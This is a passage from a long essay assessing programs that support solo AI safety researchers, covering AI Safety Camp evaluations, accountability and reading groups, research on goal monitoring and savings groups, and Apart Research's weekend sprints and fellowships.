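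He also warned against comparing the camp directly with MATS, because the camp had accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018 and he recalled MATS accepting about 3% in 2023. Another commenter, writing on behalf of MATS, put its acceptance rate at about 15% and said MATS cared more about speeding up researchers than converting newcomers. Linsefors agreed that the programs did different things. She rejected the idea of a pipeline with the camp near the start, because the camp's participants included established academics and working software engineers, and one of the previous year's leads had returned as an ordinary team member. She accepted that it was hard to divide the credit when someone had attended several programs, as one commenter had before becoming an independent researcher. She said a second report would ask people about this.

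The discussion also showed how much the result depends on what happens after someone enters the field, even when the estimate of the camp itself stays the same. Holton converted his estimate into quality-adjusted research years, a measure from another cost-effectiveness model. Assuming ten such years and a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, he got 333 years per $1 million. He then applied the other model's 20% annual discount to future work, assumed that only half of the new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the engineers' contribution, which reduced the estimate to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before people started would halve it again.

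Some readers doubted that a paid evaluator could be independent. One expected people to feel indebted to whoever pays them, even with no prospect of further work. Linsefors replied that the payment was a one-off and that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation and hadn't tried to influence it. She admitted that outsiders couldn't verify this. The organizers had never had time for a proper follow-up study and wanted to test their own beliefs. The assessment includes the unflattering 1.6% and $60,000 figures alongside the ones Holton prefers, which helps its credibility. Readers can disagree with his choices and redo the arithmetic, but they can't check his judgments about individual careers.

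### Evaluations that the camp did not commission

In the same exchange, Linsefors pointed to two evaluations that the camp had not paid for. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher with a physics doctorate interviewed a sample of participants and mentors. He liked the program but thought that what it was good for depended on many small details of how it worked. He published without first speaking to the organizers, which the camp's coordinator later welcomed because talking to them might have biased his account toward their view of the camp.

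The other evaluation, *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources*, covers the camp alongside other ways of learning about the field. Interviews and surveys like these can show what participants found helpful, but they are less useful for estimating how much difference the camp made, because participants have to guess what would have happened to them without it.

Grantmakers also evaluate the camp, but they rarely publish their reasons. One commenter on an AI Safety Camp fundraising appeal thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. When the camp was raising money for its 2026 edition, a donor was puzzled that others weren't more enthusiastic and mentioned a claim that quality had been falling. Linsefors answered that money had become scarcer across AI safety since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She also said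 that the camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so she was not surprised that some people dislike most of the projects.

Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who went on to work at Apollo Research, was inclined to ignore the usual funders because he thought they had repeatedly underrated the camp. His career supports his opinion of the camp, but it also makes him an unusually satisfied participant. A funder's refusal is also weak evidence, since a fund may reject a good program for lack of money.

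### Jobs, organizations and grants

The organizers' latest totals are larger than those in the assessment. In its appeal for the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp reported that former participants had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organizations, and that projects started at the camp had received $1.4 million in grants.

The list behind these totals has 29 positions described as jobs and at least 16 founders, which add up to at least 45, close to the stated 43. It also includes several internships and other short posts. Some people may appear more than once, and the organizers list only the positions they know about. They consider the position at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious concerns about the other leading AI companies.

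AI Safety Camp had 249 past participants when Arb Research ran its survey, and the ninth edition added about 130, not counting leads. If each of the 45 positions belonged to a different person, about 12% of these roughly 380 people would have a known job or have founded an organization. This is a minimum for how many found such work, and it doesn't show how many would have found it without the camp.

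The 10 organizations include any that former participants helped found, whether or not the idea came from the camp. The appeal names Arb Research itself, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab as three that grew out of conversations there. Ariel Gil, who works at AI Standards Lab, said it began as a camp project and that without it he would have entered the field full-time at least a year later.

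Three of the 11 projects listed received about 83% of the money: a policy project from the 2023 edition ($594,000), a project Ellen led on whether advanced AI can be controlled ($305,000), and one on modelling cooperation ($240,000). The median project received $30,000. Some of the increase from $600,000 may come from better records. In a comment under an earlier AI Safety Camp funding appeal, a former participant pointed out that his project's grant was missing and said he suspected others were too. The newer list includes a $125,000 grant that seems to be the missing one.

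### What the 2025 teams produced

AI Safety Camp (2025) lists 84 outputs from 27 projects in the camp's 2025 edition. Of these, 25 are recordings or slides of short talks for the camp's closing conference, and four are clearly papers. The other 55 include code, posts, websites, slides and a sign-up form for a course. Autostructures, a project on AI-based research tools, accounts for 17 of the 84 outputs, some of which seem to be repeats. Twenty-four of the projects have at least one listed output other than a conference talk.

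One of the four papers reports evidence that larger language models update their beliefs more consistently with the rules of probability. Another examines how models use punctuation when they reason, and its team submitted it to AAAI, a large AI conference. The third surveys methods for editing a model's internal representations, and the fourth is the paper by Demski and two of his team members.

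Four papers from 27 part-time projects seems respectable, since many of the teams never intended to write one. The count was made soon after the camp, so some of the 2025 projects will probably produce papers that are not on the list. A team from the first edition, in early 2018, did not publish its paper on reinforcement learning until December 2020, and a leading machine learning conference accepted it the following year. The count also does not measure the papers' quality. Holton declined to judge the quality of the camp's research because he thought it too difficult to assess.

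The camp had announced 32 projects for that edition, five more than appear on the list. The missing five may have failed to recruit a team, merged with another project, stopped early or not sent anything in. Even if all five failed, that would be a fairly low failure rate for unpaid teams of people who mostly hadn't worked together before.

AI Safety Camp does not seem to have published a similar list for the 2026 edition, which ended in April.

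### People who are already researchers

These studies and counts measure whether people enter the field. A solo researcher is already in it and wants to know whether the camp will help them do better work. Arb Research did not try to find this out, and its calculations assumed that established researchers get no benefit after the camp ends.

The assessment uses a simple model in which a field's output depends on the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity, and how well they are matched to projects. Holton kept only the number of researchers because he thought a short program probably couldn't change the other three factors in the long term, and because they were hard to measure. That makes sense for a funder who wants more researchers. For someone already working alone, though, the number of researchers is fixed, so any gains must come from the other three factors.

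Chris Leong attended AI Safety Camp in 2020 and led a project there in 2025. In a comment on the camp's fundraising page, he said that the weekly meetings kept him accountable, and that several times he finished work he would otherwise have put off until the next day. His team members also found useful reading and suggested ideas he would not have considered. During the project, he decided that his research question was too narrow and broadened it. The stipend reduced his worries about money, but the 2026 camp could not promise one.

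Leong describes gains in structure and feedback, but he was writing in support of a fundraiser and had enjoyed the camp enough to come back. A better test would follow researchers who were already working alone when they applied, and record how many hours they worked and what they finished in the six months before and after the camp. An experienced researcher could also compare samples of their work without knowing which came first. Keeping the same records for solo applicants who didn't get a place would help separate the camp's effect from the improvement people make anyway.

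## Accountability groups and reading groups

Chris Leong valued AI Safety Camp partly because its weekly meetings kept him accountable. A solo researcher can set up similar meetings with two or three willing people and a regular time, without applying to a program or raising money. A reading group is almost as easy to start. Both are also easy to stop attending, so whether a group lasts depends largely on whether its members have a reason to come back.

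### The accountability cycle

In an accountability group, each member states a goal for the coming week or two, reports back to the same people at the end of that period, and then sets a new goal. If someone misses a goal or doesn't report, the others respond.

Suppose a researcher tells two peers on Monday that she will repeat an experiment on a second model and write a page about the result. By the next Monday she has run the experiment but written nothing. They ask why, and she explains that the result surprised her and she spent four days looking for a bug. She sets a smaller goal of showing them the plot and a list of what she has ruled out. If she had missed the meeting, one of them would have messaged her that evening. At 15 minutes per person, the meeting takes 45 minutes a week, or about 2% of a 40-hour week.

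Following up on a missed report is the step accountability groups most easily skip. It is awkward to ask a near-stranger why they did nothing, and volunteers have no authority over each other. But if nobody reacts, the next report is easier to miss. Often the most useful response is to ask whether the goal was too big, and a penalty isn't necessary.

Silent coworking is a different arrangement, although the same people often organize both. Participants join a video call or a virtual office and do their own work. This can help a lot, as it did for the software engineer who paid students to sit alongside. But the other participants don't know what each person meant to finish, so a researcher could attend every day for a month while avoiding the hardest part of the project.

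### A Slack group for accountability

Callum McDougall founded the AI Safety Accountability Programme (ASAP) in September 2022, after a summer in Berkeley at MLAB, a training program where he was surrounded by people who cared about AI safety. In *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)*, McDougall (2022) explained that he wanted to recreate the motivation of that environment online, even in a much weaker form. At least five people from MLAB had told him they would join.

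The plan was for each member to post a short update on Slack every two weeks or so about what they had read, written, built or applied for. Weekly video calls were optional. McDougall thought that people feel less accountable in a large group, so he planned to split members into smaller groups for personal check-ins if more than about six joined. By early October at least 20 people were involved, since 14 voted to stay on Slack and six voted to move to Discord. The program kept a directory of members, with their accountability preferences, and a table of small groups. McDougall asked newcomers to check with a group's members before joining it, in case the members wanted to keep it at its current size.

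McDougall later added a note to the top of his announcement, writing that he considered the experiment mostly unsuccessful and that the group was no longer very active. He thought it had lacked a single focus, such as the software library or course material that held together two other Slack groups he knew. He also blamed himself for designing the group and its features from the top down instead of letting them develop from what members did.

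His original announcement had presented the lack of a shared subject as an advantage. Other Slack and Discord groups had a narrow topic, he wrote, and most people would benefit from more flexibility because everyone would be doing slightly different things. That flexibility probably made the updates less useful to read. Someone working through a linear algebra textbook can congratulate a member who has applied for three jobs, but can't easily tell whether they were the right jobs and learns little from the update. When everyone uses the same library, one member's update may solve another's problem, which gives people a reason to read it and reply.

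Another weakness was how much depended on one volunteer remembering to do small jobs. Commenters on the announcement reported in September, October and November that the invitation link had expired, and McDougall had to replace it by hand each time. After the October report, he joked that he should set a repeating reminder. The November repair took eight days, though a motivated newcomer could probably wait that long.

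ASAP also did not specify what would happen if someone failed to post, and McDougall expected the group to suit people who could not commit to regular times. This flexibility made it easier to join, but a member could stop taking part without breaking any agreement.

ASAP is imperfect evidence about solo researchers. McDougall created it mainly for people who hoped to work in AI safety later, and expected those already in the field to benefit slightly less. He also judged the Slack group as a whole, and a few of its subgroups may have kept meeting privately after the main channel went quiet.

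### Keeping a promise to do the wrong thing

Yonatan Cale joined ASAP on the day McDougall announced it, but he doubted that accountability was what people most needed. He thought the bottleneck was early feedback, which requires sharing early drafts. Accountability usually means promising to do a particular thing, and people may keep the promise even when the thing feels wrong or when an outsider could easily have told them they were heading in the wrong direction. He said his view came from watching people learn software development.

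An accountability group can keep someone working on the wrong plan. During Möhn's four years, for example, a group that asked him every fortnight whether he had sent off his job applications might only have helped him carry out a mistaken plan more quickly.

The objection is weaker for people who have a good plan but don't follow it, which may describe many of those who look for accountability. It also applies more to what members report than to reporting itself. A member who reports "I worked on the proof for ten hours" gives the others nothing to examine. If the goal is to send them two pages of the proof, they can at least say where they stopped following it. If they can't tell whether the theorem matters, the member needs to get criticism separately from people who can.

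### Open meetings and writing groups

Effective Accountability was a more relaxed version of the same idea for people who were looking for jobs or working on their own projects. *Introducing Effective Accountability* describes its weekly meetings, which lasted less than an hour. Participants set intentions for the week, planned how to follow through on them, looked for accountability partners and celebrated their rejections. The meetings were free, anyone could drop in, and nobody had to speak.

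The organizers have since added a notice that they are not running the public group "at this time". They don't explain why, so the format may not be the reason. But a meeting where attendance and talking are both optional leaves out most of the accountability cycle. The group may work better as a place to find a partner for a stricter arrangement, which was one of its stated purposes.

The organizers also advertised frequent coworking in EA Gather, a virtual office for people in effective altruism. The office has outlasted the public meetings but doesn't seem busy. In March 2026, Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a directory that also covers online groups, rated it "semi-active".

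Writing groups come closer to what Cale wanted. In spring 2026, *Join my AI Safety Writing group* invited people who write about AI safety in any form, including fiction and poetry, to sign up for a new group by 12 April. It proposed a two-hour video call every week or fortnight. Members would write quietly for the first hour, then spend the second sharing what they had written, asking for feedback on specific parts, and commenting on each other's work. This format combines silent coworking with a report, which members give by sharing the work itself. The organizer had not yet set a meeting time, and there seems to be no public record of whether the group ever started or is still meeting.

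The second hour limits the size of such a group. Five members get 12 minutes each, enough to read a page aloud and hear a few reactions. Ten members get six minutes each, so they would have to split up or take turns.

*Learning by writing in groups* describes a design that saves some of this time. Between two and ten people each write one to three pages every week or two, then meet for about an hour to read and comment on one another's documents. Everyone reads at once, so nobody has to wait for a turn. Each member has six pages to read in a group of four who write two pages each, but 27 in a group of ten who write three pages each, which would take 54 minutes at two minutes a page. Eleven students at Swarthmore College used a similar format for a course on choosing which global problems to work on. They spent an hour of each class giving written feedback and another hour in one-to-one conversations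 about the pieces they most wanted to discuss.

The idea isn't new, and it doesn't solve everything. Möhn's own remote writing group did not keep him in the field.

The public record probably makes accountability groups look less durable than they are. Organizers post announcements when they need strangers to join. Three friends who have called each other every Monday for two years have no reason to announce it, so their group is left out of the record.

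### Testing the mechanism in other fields

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of accountability groups for alignment researchers. Psychologists have run many on people trying to lose weight, exercise more or control their blood pressure. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 studies with almost 20,000 participants. Each study randomly assigned some people to a program that encouraged them to monitor their progress, and compared them with people who got less encouragement or none.

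The researchers expressed the results as a standardized difference:

*d* = (average of the monitoring group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The programs had a very large effect on how often people monitored themselves (1.98) and a small-to-medium effect on whether they reached their goals (0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.48). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means about 66% of the monitoring group did better than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

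| What people monitored or measured | Effect on goals (*d*) | Share above the comparison average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | 0.40 | 66% |
| Monitored in public | 0.55 | 71% |
| Monitored in private, reported to someone | 0.47 | 68% |
| Monitored in private, told nobody | 0.19 | 58% |
| Monitored behavior; study measured behavior | 0.79 | 79% |
| Monitored behavior; study measured results | 0.14 | 56% |
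| Monitored results; study measured results | 0.62 | 73% |
| Monitored results; study measured behavior | 0.17 | 57% |

The percentages are Harkin and colleagues' effect sizes, converted using the bell curve. The 0.14 and 0.17 effects are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The effect was more than twice as large when people reported their progress as when they kept it to themselves, which is encouraging for accountability groups. It was also larger when people wrote the information down (0.43 compared with 0.29). Such programs may work partly because people tend to avoid finding out how they are doing, a habit called the ostrich problem, and a fixed reporting date makes this harder.

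The true effects may be smaller. The results had the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing findings go unpublished, and a standard correction for this cut the overall effect from 0.40 to 0.19. The researchers think the correction goes too far, because it can be misleading when studies vary as much as these did. The studies with at least 35 people in each group gave an effect of 0.33. Better-designed studies also tended to find smaller effects. The comparison of public and private monitoring relies on different studies, so the programs that asked for reports may have differed in other ways.

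In the last four rows of the table, which matter most for research, people who monitored their behavior changed it, but their results did not reliably improve. Someone who tracks their snacks, for instance, might eat fewer of them without losing weight. By analogy, a researcher who reports hours at the desk should expect to spend more hours there. As Cale pointed out, whether this produces better research depends on what they do with those hours. Monitoring can even backfire. In one study that Harkin and colleagues cite, people who used a meter to track their exposure to ultraviolet light spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one.

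### Savings groups in Chile

The meta-analysis cannot show how much the other people in a group matter. *Saving more in groups* (Kast, Meier and Pomeranz, 2018) tested this more directly with low-income entrepreneurs in Chile who had microcredit loans and already met every week or two, in groups of about 10 to 20, to repay them.

In the researchers' first experiment, 2,687 borrowers in 196 groups could open a savings account. Half of the groups, chosen at random, also received a savings program. Members could announce a weekly deposit goal for the next three months, and at each meeting they checked bank deposit slips to see who had met their goal. Members who met their goal got a sticker, and those who collected enough stickers got a diploma. A quarter of the groups got only the account, and the last quarter got an account that paid 5% interest after inflation instead of 0.3%.

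Over a year, people in the savings program made 3.7 times as many deposits as those with only the basic account, but that was an average of only about 1.1 deposits, compared with 0.3. Their average balance almost doubled, from about $9 to $17. The higher interest rate hardly changed the number of deposits. A goal and a group produced a large change in a minority of members, but more than half of those who opened an account never added to their first deposit.

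A year later, the researchers dropped the meetings and recruited 871 people who had opened accounts, owned a mobile phone and were interested in text messages to help them save. Everyone set a weekly goal. One random group got a weekly text about whether they had made their deposit, and a "savings buddy" they had chosen got the same information. Another group had no buddy, but their weekly text also gave the percentage of similar people who had deposited that week. The rest got no texts.

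During the three months of messages, people offered either kind of text made almost three times as many deposits as people offered none (about 0.41 each, compared with 0.14), but the effect ended when the messages stopped. Adding a buddy had no measurable benefit. People with a buddy made 0.24 more deposits than the group without texts, and those who got only information about others made 0.30 more, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is surprising because many participants had chosen their buddy for being strict, and only 5% had chosen someone relaxed and understanding. Kast and colleagues roughly estimated that the texts achieved at least 75% of the effect of the savings groups, though they warn that the two experiments took place in different years with different samples.

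These results suggest that regular follow-up matters more than social pressure. A solo researcher who can't find a group might get much of the benefit from one reliable person, or even an automatic message, asking every week whether they did what they planned. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of feedback from that of a simple reminder, so they don't know how little follow-up would be enough.

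The experiments also help explain what happened to ASAP. The borrowers already had to meet because of their loans, yet they made fewer deposits as the year went on. The effect of the texts didn't fade during the three months. The researchers suggest this may be because the messages kept arriving unless people opted out, whereas group members had to choose to attend each time. ASAP members had to choose to write an update every fortnight, and nothing else required them to open Slack.

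### Why research is harder to monitor

An accountability group can check a member's savings much more easily than a member's claim to understand a paper better than last week. A deposit slip proves in seconds that someone has saved money, everyone in the group understands it, and $5 in one account is worth the same as $5 in another. Hours and pages are easier to measure than understanding, but a researcher can increase both without learning anything.

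A savings goal also usually makes sense for the whole three months, while a research goal can become obsolete within days. If a simple test shows that an idea can't work, the best use of the week may be to abandon the plan and write down why. A group that only counts completed goals will record this as a failure, and members who want to look reliable will learn to choose safe tasks.

Even in Chile, it was unclear whether saving was the right goal. Participants were borrowing at 90% annual interest, so many of them might have done better to repay their loans instead. Still, a small reserve can be useful in an emergency, and using the extra savings to pay down a three-month loan would have avoided only about 70 cents in interest. The groups were good at getting people to make deposits but weren't designed to assess whether saving was wise, and Kast and colleagues say they can't tell whether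 the program made people better off.

An accountability group for researchers can reduce these problems by asking members to share concrete work, such as a plot, a failed proof with the gap marked, or an email asking an expert for comments. It can also count a well-explained change of plan as a completed goal. Neither rule is foolproof, but both give the group more to discuss than whether someone worked hard.

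### One session of a reading group

Reading groups avoid many of these difficulties because their members share a task with a clear endpoint. Everyone reads the same text by the same date, and the group soon notices if someone hasn't done the reading.

The AISafety.com Reading Group is one of the longest-running. Its members met on Skype in its earlier years. According to the announcement of *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327*, they now meet on Thursdays at 20:45 Central European Time in EA Gather, the virtual office that also hosts coworking. That is the middle of a working afternoon in New York and before five on Friday morning in Japan, where Möhn lived.

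The members begin with small talk and introductions. The host then summarizes the text for about half an hour, so people who only skimmed it can still follow. For session 327, the text was Nina Panickssery's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. The group then discusses the text and whatever else comes up. Before leaving, the members choose the next session's text. The organizers put the presentation on YouTube and do most of their planning on Discord.

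This format makes few demands. Someone who misses a week can watch the summary and come back for the next text, whereas in a research project a teammate might be waiting for their results. It also provides continuity, since 327 sessions at one a week would take more than six years, longer than most alignment grants and many research jobs. Alignment Ecosystem Development rated the group as active in March 2026 but listed its meetings as fortnightly, so it may have slowed down.

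Members can sometimes put questions directly to researchers whose work they read. According to the invitation in *AI Safety Reading Group*, Stuart Armstrong presented his own research agenda to the group during its Skype years, and earlier guests included Paul Christiano and Abram Demski. The group's usual sessions have no guest and depend on how well the host and members understand the text.

In other groups, members share the work of presenting. The AI Safety Evals Reading Group, which meets weekly online, lists the presenter of each session and often links to a recording. On 21 July 2026, Saumya Chaturvedi presented a paper on monitoring character traits in language models. A week later, Andreas Turanski ran an unrecorded session in which members split into small breakout groups to discuss what they were reading. Presenters probably learn more than listeners, because they have to explain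 the argument and answer questions about it. Volunteering to present also gives a solo researcher a deadline.

### What journal clubs suggest about learning

Medicine's version of the reading group is the journal club, where doctors and other health workers meet to critique research papers, usually to get better at judging evidence. In *The use of journal clubs to teach evidence-based medicine to health professionals*, Ilic, de Voogt and Oldroyd (2020) looked for randomized trials of these clubs and found only five, with 378 participants in total.

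People in journal clubs scored slightly higher on knowledge tests than people taught in other ways, with a standardized difference of 0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.39). On the same bell-curve conversion as before, 56% of club members would score above the other group's average, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 65%. The trials also found no significant difference in attitudes or in whether people used evidence at work.

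Ilic and colleagues found too little evidence to support the clubs, but they did not show that the clubs don't work. The comparison groups received some other form of teaching. A solo researcher may have no such alternative, so the realistic comparison could be leaving papers unread, and no trial in the review tested that comparison. The researchers also suggested studying more interactive formats that include feedback, which a half-hour summary does not provide.

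The case for reading groups is therefore modest but plausible. They get people to read regularly and hear objections they would not have thought of, but there is little evidence that this makes them better researchers.

### From reading papers to doing research

Reading groups rarely discuss members' own work. A published text is finished, available to everyone and interesting to most attendees, while a member's draft may interest only two of them. The draft's author may also not want strangers to see its mistakes, especially if the session is posted on YouTube. Turns would also be infrequent. If ten members took turns, each would get feedback every ten weeks in a group that met weekly, and every 20 weeks, most of a six-month grant, in one that met fortnightly.

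The AISafety.com group's next session, *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, came closer. The host gave a joint presentation with a participant named Petr, who had written about the chapter under discussion. They disagreed about its conclusion and had put "quite a bit of effort" into understanding each other beforehand. Petr had a critic who had prepared, which solo researchers seldom get. But the main reading was still a chapter of a published book.

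The Kings AI Reading Group, which meets online, welcomes unfinished work. Its organizers invite members to present ideas and experiments they want to try out on others, as well as reviews of existing research. They normally publish the details of each presentation but will keep them private on request. Other reading groups could easily do the same by reserving, say, every fourth session for a member's draft and not recording it.

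Documented cases of an alignment reading group turning into a research collaboration are hard to find. The closest example is probably Demski's 2025 team at AI Safety Camp, where two people who attended his weekly talks became his co-authors. But that team had already agreed to work on a project, and Demski had a paper that needed revising. A reading group that agrees only on next week's text has no similar work for its members to share.

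Members who want a collaboration will probably have to propose one. A session on an experimental paper is a good time to do so, because a member can suggest repeating the paper's main result on a different model and ask who wants to help. If two or three people agree, they have a shared task and can start reporting to each other the following week.

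## Weekend research sprints

A research sprint helps members of a reading group begin a project together by setting a start date and a deadline about two days later. Apart Research, a remote-first AI safety organization, runs sprints roughly once a month and invites the best teams into longer programs.

### Friday evening to Monday morning

Apart picks a topic for each sprint, such as AI manipulation in January 2026 and biosecurity in April. People take part on Discord or at a local site. According to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints*, participants get starter code and project ideas, can ask mentors questions on Discord, and can join partway through.

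The timetable below comes from an earlier sprint, which Apart announced in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*. The Japanese times are conversions.

| Step | Central Europe | US Pacific coast | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening talk, then splitting into teams | Fri 19:00 | Fri 10:00 | Sat 03:00 |
| Work begins | Fri 20:30 | Fri 11:30 | Sat 04:30 |
| Reports due | Mon 04:00 | Sun 19:00 | Mon 12:00 |
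| Awards and short talks by teams | Wed 17:00 | Wed 08:00 | Thu 01:00 |

Participants had 90 minutes to hear the introduction and find a team, then 55.5 hours to do the research. For its Global South AI Safety Hackathon in June 2026, Apart allowed 48 hours and asked for a report of 4 to 8 pages. If three people each work 25 of those hours, the team puts in 75 person-hours, about a tenth of what a five-person AI Safety Camp team can do in 14 weeks. Seventy-five person-hours is enough for one small experiment or a first version of a dataset.

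Newcomers often misjudge what kind of result to aim for. AI Safety México, which ran two of the June sites, held a three-hour rehearsal on the first day and found that many participants expected to ship a product. Its mentors then had time to steer the teams toward research questions.

*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of more than 40 judges who score the reports on novelty, impact, rigor and clarity. The organizers expected at least 100 teams, so each judge would have about five reports to read if two judges read each one. Under the older timetable, they would have 61 hours to read them, in the middle of a working week.

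Judges can also leave written comments, which are usually short. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* includes two judges' comments on a project about "sleeper agents", models with hidden behavior activated by a trigger. Both praised the work in a few sentences, and neither identified an error. Organizers tend to publish comments on projects they liked, so weaker teams may receive more criticism. Still, a solo researcher should expect a score and a paragraph rather than the detailed criticism a supervisor would give.

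### The Studio and the Fellowship

Good teams can go on to develop the weekend's idea in the Studio, and then try to turn it into a paper in the Fellowship. The lengths and costs in this table come from Apart Research's November 2025 funding appeal. The selection rates come from Apart's fellowship page, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*.

| Stage | Length | Who gets in | Intended result | Stated cost |
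| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | 48 hours | Anyone, though some sites select | Short report | $12,500 per event of 300 or more people |
| Studio | 4–6 weeks | Usually the top 5–20% of projects | Polished post and research proposal | $1,000 per participant |
| Fellowship | 4–6 months | About 40% of Studio participants | Conference paper | $5,000 per participant |

The two selection rates multiply to roughly a 2–8% chance that a sprint project reaches the Fellowship. That is similar to the 3–10% acceptance rates at selective full-time programs, but researchers who don't reach the Fellowship still have a report from the sprint.

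After the invitation, the team has about two weeks to turn its report into a polished post. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* says that every member who wants to continue must submit a form. Participants can then spend about four weeks writing a research proposal, possibly as part of a grant application. *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* tells them to direct their own projects. They spend about five minutes each week filling in a progress form and can book feedback sessions with staff on Discord.

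The Fellowship adds a research project manager and closer contact with advisors. Fellows bring their own research idea, work on it for at least 10 hours a week, and become lead authors of any paper. They can list Apart as their affiliation. By default they get no stipend, but Apart provides computing power and helps with conference travel and grant applications. In 2025, Apart helped one team win £60,000 from the UK AI Security Institute.

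The program provides several things a solo researcher lacks and lets the researcher keep their own question. Its main gap is expert criticism. Apart says its fellowship teams have mostly project managers and only "low-touch expert involvement". This lets it support more teams but makes the program stronger on structure than on feedback.

The fellowship's format may be changing. Foresight Institute's 2026 profile of Apart's chief executive, *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, describes an Apart Fellowship that lasts 6–8 weeks, full-time and in person. In May 2026, Apart's fellowship page still described the remote version. Anyone with a job or caring responsibilities may want to check which version is on offer before planning around it.

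Apart also runs fellowships with partner organizations, and some of these fellowships take direct applications. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* invites people to join part-time projects on specifying and checking software. People can apply without doing a sprint first, but they work on a mentor's project instead of their own.

### Apart's results so far

Apart Research publishes running totals but doesn't update them all at the same time. The columns below come from its mid-2025 fundraising page, its November appeal, and the early 2026 description on its Meetup page.

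| | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | Early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 6,000+ |
| Sprints and hackathons | 42 | 45 | 55 |
| Reports | not given | 485 | not given |
| Studio participants | 40 | 45 | not given |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 | not given |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Placements at organizations | 26 | 30 | not given |

The publication count is probably out of date. It didn't change between mid-2025 and early 2026, although the November appeal mentions a paper newly accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The January 2026 sprint on manipulation added 70 reports and the June hackathon added 216, bringing the total to at least 771.

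Dividing these totals does not give success rates. For example, the 105 fellows outnumber the 45 Studio participants because Apart started the Fellowship in 2023 and added the Studio only in late 2024, so most fellows never went through the Studio.

The share of people who finish can't be calculated by dividing 485 reports by 5,000 participants (9.7%), because reports usually have several authors and someone who attends four sprints may count as four participants. The January sprint is a slightly better guide because it was a single event, with more than 500 participants and 70 projects. If the average team had three members, about 210 people submitted something, or at most 42% of participants.

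The other ratios have similar problems. Several fellows can share one paper, and one fellow can write several. A person can get a job without becoming a fellow, and a fellow might have got the same job anyway. Luke Marks, a former fellow who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the program saved him 1.5 to 2 years. But Apart selected his case as a success story, and nobody seems to have compared its fellows with teams that narrowly missed a place.

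Cost estimates also vary. At $12,500 for 300 people, a sprint costs about $42 per participant. In mid-2025, Apart put the figure at $200 for three people, or about $67 each. It also told donors that $100,000 would produce four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 per paper. But on the same page, it asked for $954,800 to run the organization for a year and publish 10 to 15 papers, or between $64,000 and $95,000 per paper. That range is too high because it counts the whole budget, including the sprints, as the cost of the papers. The $25,000 figure probably leaves out some of the staff and overhead costs of producing them.

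### The Bogotá site

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the results, costs and mistakes of running one hackathon site. The June 2026 event had 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Jose Gelves, a political scientist with a full-time job, had six weeks to prepare the Bogotá site and had never attended a hackathon when he started.

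The organizer had room for about 40 people and received 179 applications. He accepted about 60, expecting some not to come, and 33 arrived at a rented house on Friday. Sunday was a national election day, which kept at least one accepted applicant away and made others arrive late or leave early. Twelve people stayed until 5 a.m. to finish. Of the 33 participants, 25 submitted a report, producing 11 projects in total.

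Those 11 projects made up 5% of the 216 submissions but won two of the six prizes and two of the seven honorable mentions. One prize went to a team that built a dataset of attacks that Colombian armed groups carried out with modified commercial drones. Andres Mosquera won the other as the sole author of a project that examined which steps in a model's reasoning anchor social bias.

The prizes exaggerate Bogotá's lead somewhat, because Apart reserved three of the six for Latin American teams, which didn't have to beat the whole field to win them. It is fairer to compare how the projects ranked among all submissions. Gelves published a table of all 17 sites, condensed here to show how many of each city's projects reached the top 20%. The last row shows what remains of the 216 submissions and the 43 places in the top 20% after subtracting the listed cities.

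| Location | Projects | In the top 20% | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bogotá | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| São Paulo | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Cape Town | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| New Delhi | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Mérida and Guadalajara | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| Nine other cities | 45 | 8 | 18% |
| Everywhere else | 87 | 13 | 15% |

Results varied widely between sites, and some of that is chance. If every project had a 20% chance of reaching the top 20%, a site with 11 projects would have six or more there only about 1.2% of the time. But with 17 sites, the chance that at least one would have a result that unlikely could be as high as 20%. The organizer of the best site is also the most likely to publish a long account of it.

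The city counts are rough because they depend on where participants said they were. AI Safety México counted 19 projects from its two sites and remote participants, five more than the table shows for Mérida and Guadalajara. The Da Nang event page, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, lists 16 attendees, but the table has only one project from there, which ranked in the top 5%.

### Why Bogotá did well

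Working in the same room doesn't seem to explain this, because the other 16 cities also had physical sites. Together, they placed 24 of 118 projects in the top 20%, almost exactly the average. Projects from everywhere else did slightly worse, at 15%, but chance could easily produce that difference. Four of the six prizes went to teams outside the listed cities, including one that took part remotely from Cali. Being together may have made the weekend more enjoyable and kept people working, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for a good report.

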